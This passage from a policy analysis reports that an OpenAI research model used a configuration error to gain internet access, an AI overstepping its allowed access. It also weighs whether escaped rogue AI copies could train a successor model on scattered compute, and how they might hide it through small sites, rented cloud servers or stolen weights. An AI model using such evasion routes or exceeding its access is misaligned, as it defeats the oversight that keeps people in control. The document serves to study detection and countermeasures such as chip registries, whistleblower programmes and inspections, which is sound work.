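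A population whose budget was not growing would have less reason to wait. Without the investment term, the limit rises to about eight and a half months. But training for longer would not let the population catch up with competing companies whose budgets do grow.

### Rahman's results in an open race

Rahman's main results assume runs of 740 days, about 5.4 times the limit at present rates. In an open race, the same machines would do less than a fifth of that work before their model went out of date.

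- The 625 nodes that match the compute of Llama 3.1 405B in two years would reach about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 4.5 months, roughly twice the compute of DeepSeek-V3.
- The largest configuration, with 4,706 nodes costing $3.8 billion, would reach about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶. That is slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, a model from 2023.

These figures account for the inefficiency of scattered training but not for the loss from training models that are too small for their compute. That loss is smaller in the shorter run. With 625 nodes, the amount of text would fall from 26 times the optimum to about 5 times. Judging by Rahman's other configurations, the model-size adjustment would then rise from 0.32 to about 0.7, so centralized-equivalent compute would fall from 1.2 × 10²⁵ to about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a factor of two and a half rather than five.

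Rahman argues that even six-month runs would exceed the relevant regulatory thresholds by wide margins. That is true of the proposed treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but not of higher ones. The 34-node configuration would only just reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, after two years, and would reach about a quarter of that in six months. Exceeding a fixed legal threshold is also weak evidence that a model can compete with others that improve every few months.

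### Beating the weights that anyone can download

A successor matters only if it is better than the best weights the population could otherwise get. Open models are the easiest alternative, and in 2026 they trailed the best closed models by only about four months. Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open models, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind the United States. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

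Such a short lag sets a very high standard for training from scratch. Suppose a population starts a 4.5-month run today and open models stay four months behind closed ones. When the run ends, the best open model will be as good as the closed models were about two weeks after the run began. To beat it, the population would have to start almost level with the leading companies. With a seven-month lag, it would have to beat the models those companies had two and a half months before the run began.

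No scattered training run has come close to keeping pace with developers. Even Covenant-72B only matched an open model from 2023. A population could instead download a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 GB at 8 bits per parameter) in about an hour and a half over a 1 Gbps link.

Adopting someone else's model would make the population more capable without any self-improvement. If the copies distrusted the model's goals, they could train it further to suit them, which would take much less compute than pretraining. The standard is also easier to meet for post-training, because the population can start from the newest open weights. But it still has to gain more from post-training than it would from switching to the next open release.

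Escaped copies of a closed frontier model would start perhaps four to seven months ahead of the open models, which would take about that long to catch up. Any population that stole a leading company's newest weights would immediately have a frontier model and even less reason to train its own.

The standard would stop rising if developers stopped publishing their weights. Kryś and colleagues suggest that decentralized training could then become especially significant as another route to capable models. A population would still have the last open release, and any improvement it made would stay useful for longer.

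### Where the pauses and pacing proposals stand

These comparisons all assume that the leading companies keep advancing. In the forum exchange, Greenblatt worried mainly about rogue AIs in a world where those companies had slowed down. In the second half of 2026, many people at those companies began to call for a slowdown.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that the world lacks the tools to deliberately control the pace of AI progress. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues use "pacing" in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) to mean controlling when AIs above a given level of capability are developed in a given jurisdiction.

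OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October after a security overhaul, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw in widely* (2026). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

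In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposed legislation and some voluntary steps. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect its weights better and improve the model's alignment. Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

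Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue during Anthropic's pretraining delay. Anthropic says it will wait longer if its safeguards are not good enough in January. The company is also testing a rule that requires it to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to make the next one more capable. Amodei wants a law that would require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days.

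*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the original date or the new one, and that the company kept releasing products.

Larsen and Dean (2026) go much further in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They propose that companies disclose how they use their compute, have independent auditors check the figures, and move much of that compute away from capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period of very rapid AI-driven improvement) by a year. Their colleague Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risks very small will require many years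 of slowdown.

### How much a slowdown would help a scattered population

A delay of six weeks would hardly matter. When frontier compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by a factor of 1.2 in six weeks, so the delay would shrink a 1,000-fold gap to about 830-fold. The table shows how long such a gap would take to close if the slowdown lasted.

| Decentralized growth per year | Frontier growth per year | Time to close a 1,000-fold gap |
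|---|---|---|
| 20× | 5× | 5.0 years |
| 20× | 2× | 3.0 years |
| 20× | none | 2.3 years |
| 5× | none | 4.3 years |
| 5× | 5× | never |

Even if frontier runs stopped growing completely, decentralized runs would need more than two years of their fastest growth to catch up.

A long slowdown would help the population in other ways before it caught up. The population could train for up to two years before its methods and hardware fell badly behind, so Rahman's larger results would apply. Open models would improve more slowly, so a successor the population trained itself would be worth having for longer. If the companies learned that a rogue population was still training, they might feel they had to start racing again.

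The benefit depends on what slows down. Anthropic's delay affects one large pretraining run, while its smaller research projects continue to improve its software. If spending on frontier training stopped growing but hardware and software improved as before, the longest useful run would be eight and a half months rather than two years. If companies kept improving their models but released them later, the population would fall further behind the companies' private models, although the open models it had to beat might also come out later.

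Rogue AIs that relied on other developers' models and published research would slow down if those developers did. Chinese developers rely on American companies in similar ways. Some train on the outputs of American models, and others adopt methods that American companies have already proven. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice as far as now, if they could not follow American companies closely. Lifland and colleagues expect a slowdown in the United States to slow Chinese companies for the same reason.

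Larsen and Dean's plan might also reduce what rogue AIs could earn. In their example, the share of a company's compute that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. That would probably make AI services cheaper, leaving rogue AIs that sell similar services with less money to rent compute.

### Whether a large run could stay hidden

*Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, a forum post, argues that an escaped AI would have to hide, improve itself and gather resources, and that each task interferes with the others. Large training runs, for example, would make the AI easier to notice. It could alternate between the three tasks, but that would take time, and other AI projects would advance in the meantime. One commenter replied that large runs are easy to keep secret, since outsiders know nothing about the training runs of several small AI companies. The author answered that whoever supplies those companies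 with data centres presumably knows who the customers are.

Keeping a run out of the news is much easier than hiding it from suppliers, banks and governments. But Rahman found that the individual sites in a scattered run could be hard to detect. A site with the computing power of 16 H100s is far too small to stand out the way a frontier data centre does. Even if inspectors found one, they might not be able to prove that it was part of a larger run.

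Both claims can be true, because a small site can escape notice while the whole operation is too big to hide. Rahman's two-node configuration costs $1.6 million, which would attract little attention, but it provides less than half the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. The 625-node configuration costs $441 million, and Rahman expects that a private group's purchases on that scale would be easy to detect. So the runs that are easiest to hide are also the least likely to produce a useful successor.

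A slowdown would weaken this protection. Rahman's 34 nodes need two years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Reaching it in 4.5 months would take at least 180 nodes, and probably more because efficiency falls as replicas are added. During a slowdown, a population could use fewer machines for longer, though the risk of discovery would grow over time.

### Registries, whistleblowers and inspections

Rahman reviews possible countermeasures and recommends four, with these ratings:

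| Measure | Effect on non-state groups | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration of clusters with over 1,280 GB of chip memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |

Whistleblower programmes could start immediately, since they need no changes to the chips. Rahman would model them on the American programme for reporting financial crime, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of any resulting penalty. A scattered operation has more sites to set up and maintain than a single cluster, so it needs more staff, any of whom could report it.

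The memory rule closes a gap in the proposed treaty, which would have required registration only above a certain computing power. Someone could have stayed under that limit with older chips that have a lot of memory for their speed. Rahman calculates that under the memory rule, a model of the same quality would need about five times as many nodes, and a 10²⁵ FLOP run would cost about 50% more.

Inspections have a precedent in nuclear arms control. The United States and Russia inspected each other's facilities 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. Evidence from one training site could reveal the others. But with newer methods, training can continue after a few sites are lost, so Rahman recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time.

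*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman works, concludes that these measures would make it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep such an operation secret. It assumes a treaty under which governments have already located most of the world's AI chips, and an operation with tens of thousands of nodes, each visited by technicians. The largest configuration in Rahman's paper, by contrast, has 4,706 nodes.

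This picture would apply poorly to a rogue population that rented its servers. The chips would belong to a legitimate cloud company and could all be in the registry, which would show who owned them but not what the customer was doing. Its technicians would maintain the machines without knowing about the training run. Whistleblowers would have to be the population's human helpers or cloud employees who noticed something odd about a customer.

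Checks on customers would therefore matter more. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer in 2025 that fears about decentralized training were overstated, because only about a dozen companies owned data centres with enough compute for a frontier model. Cloud companies already collect data on how much compute their customers use, and a government programme for sharing that data could reveal a customer who had split a large training run among several providers. However, Kryś and colleagues warned the same year that work on identity checks and workload monitoring was moving too slowly.

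They also worried that nobody could shut down a training network with no central point of control. All the public runs so far have relied on some central service, so this problem has not yet arisen.

The order in which governments act could matter a great deal. If they began a long slowdown before cloud companies could reliably identify large customers, a scattered population would have more time to train while developers advanced more slowly, with little extra risk of discovery. If cloud companies could already identify those customers, the same slowdown would also give investigators two years to find the population.
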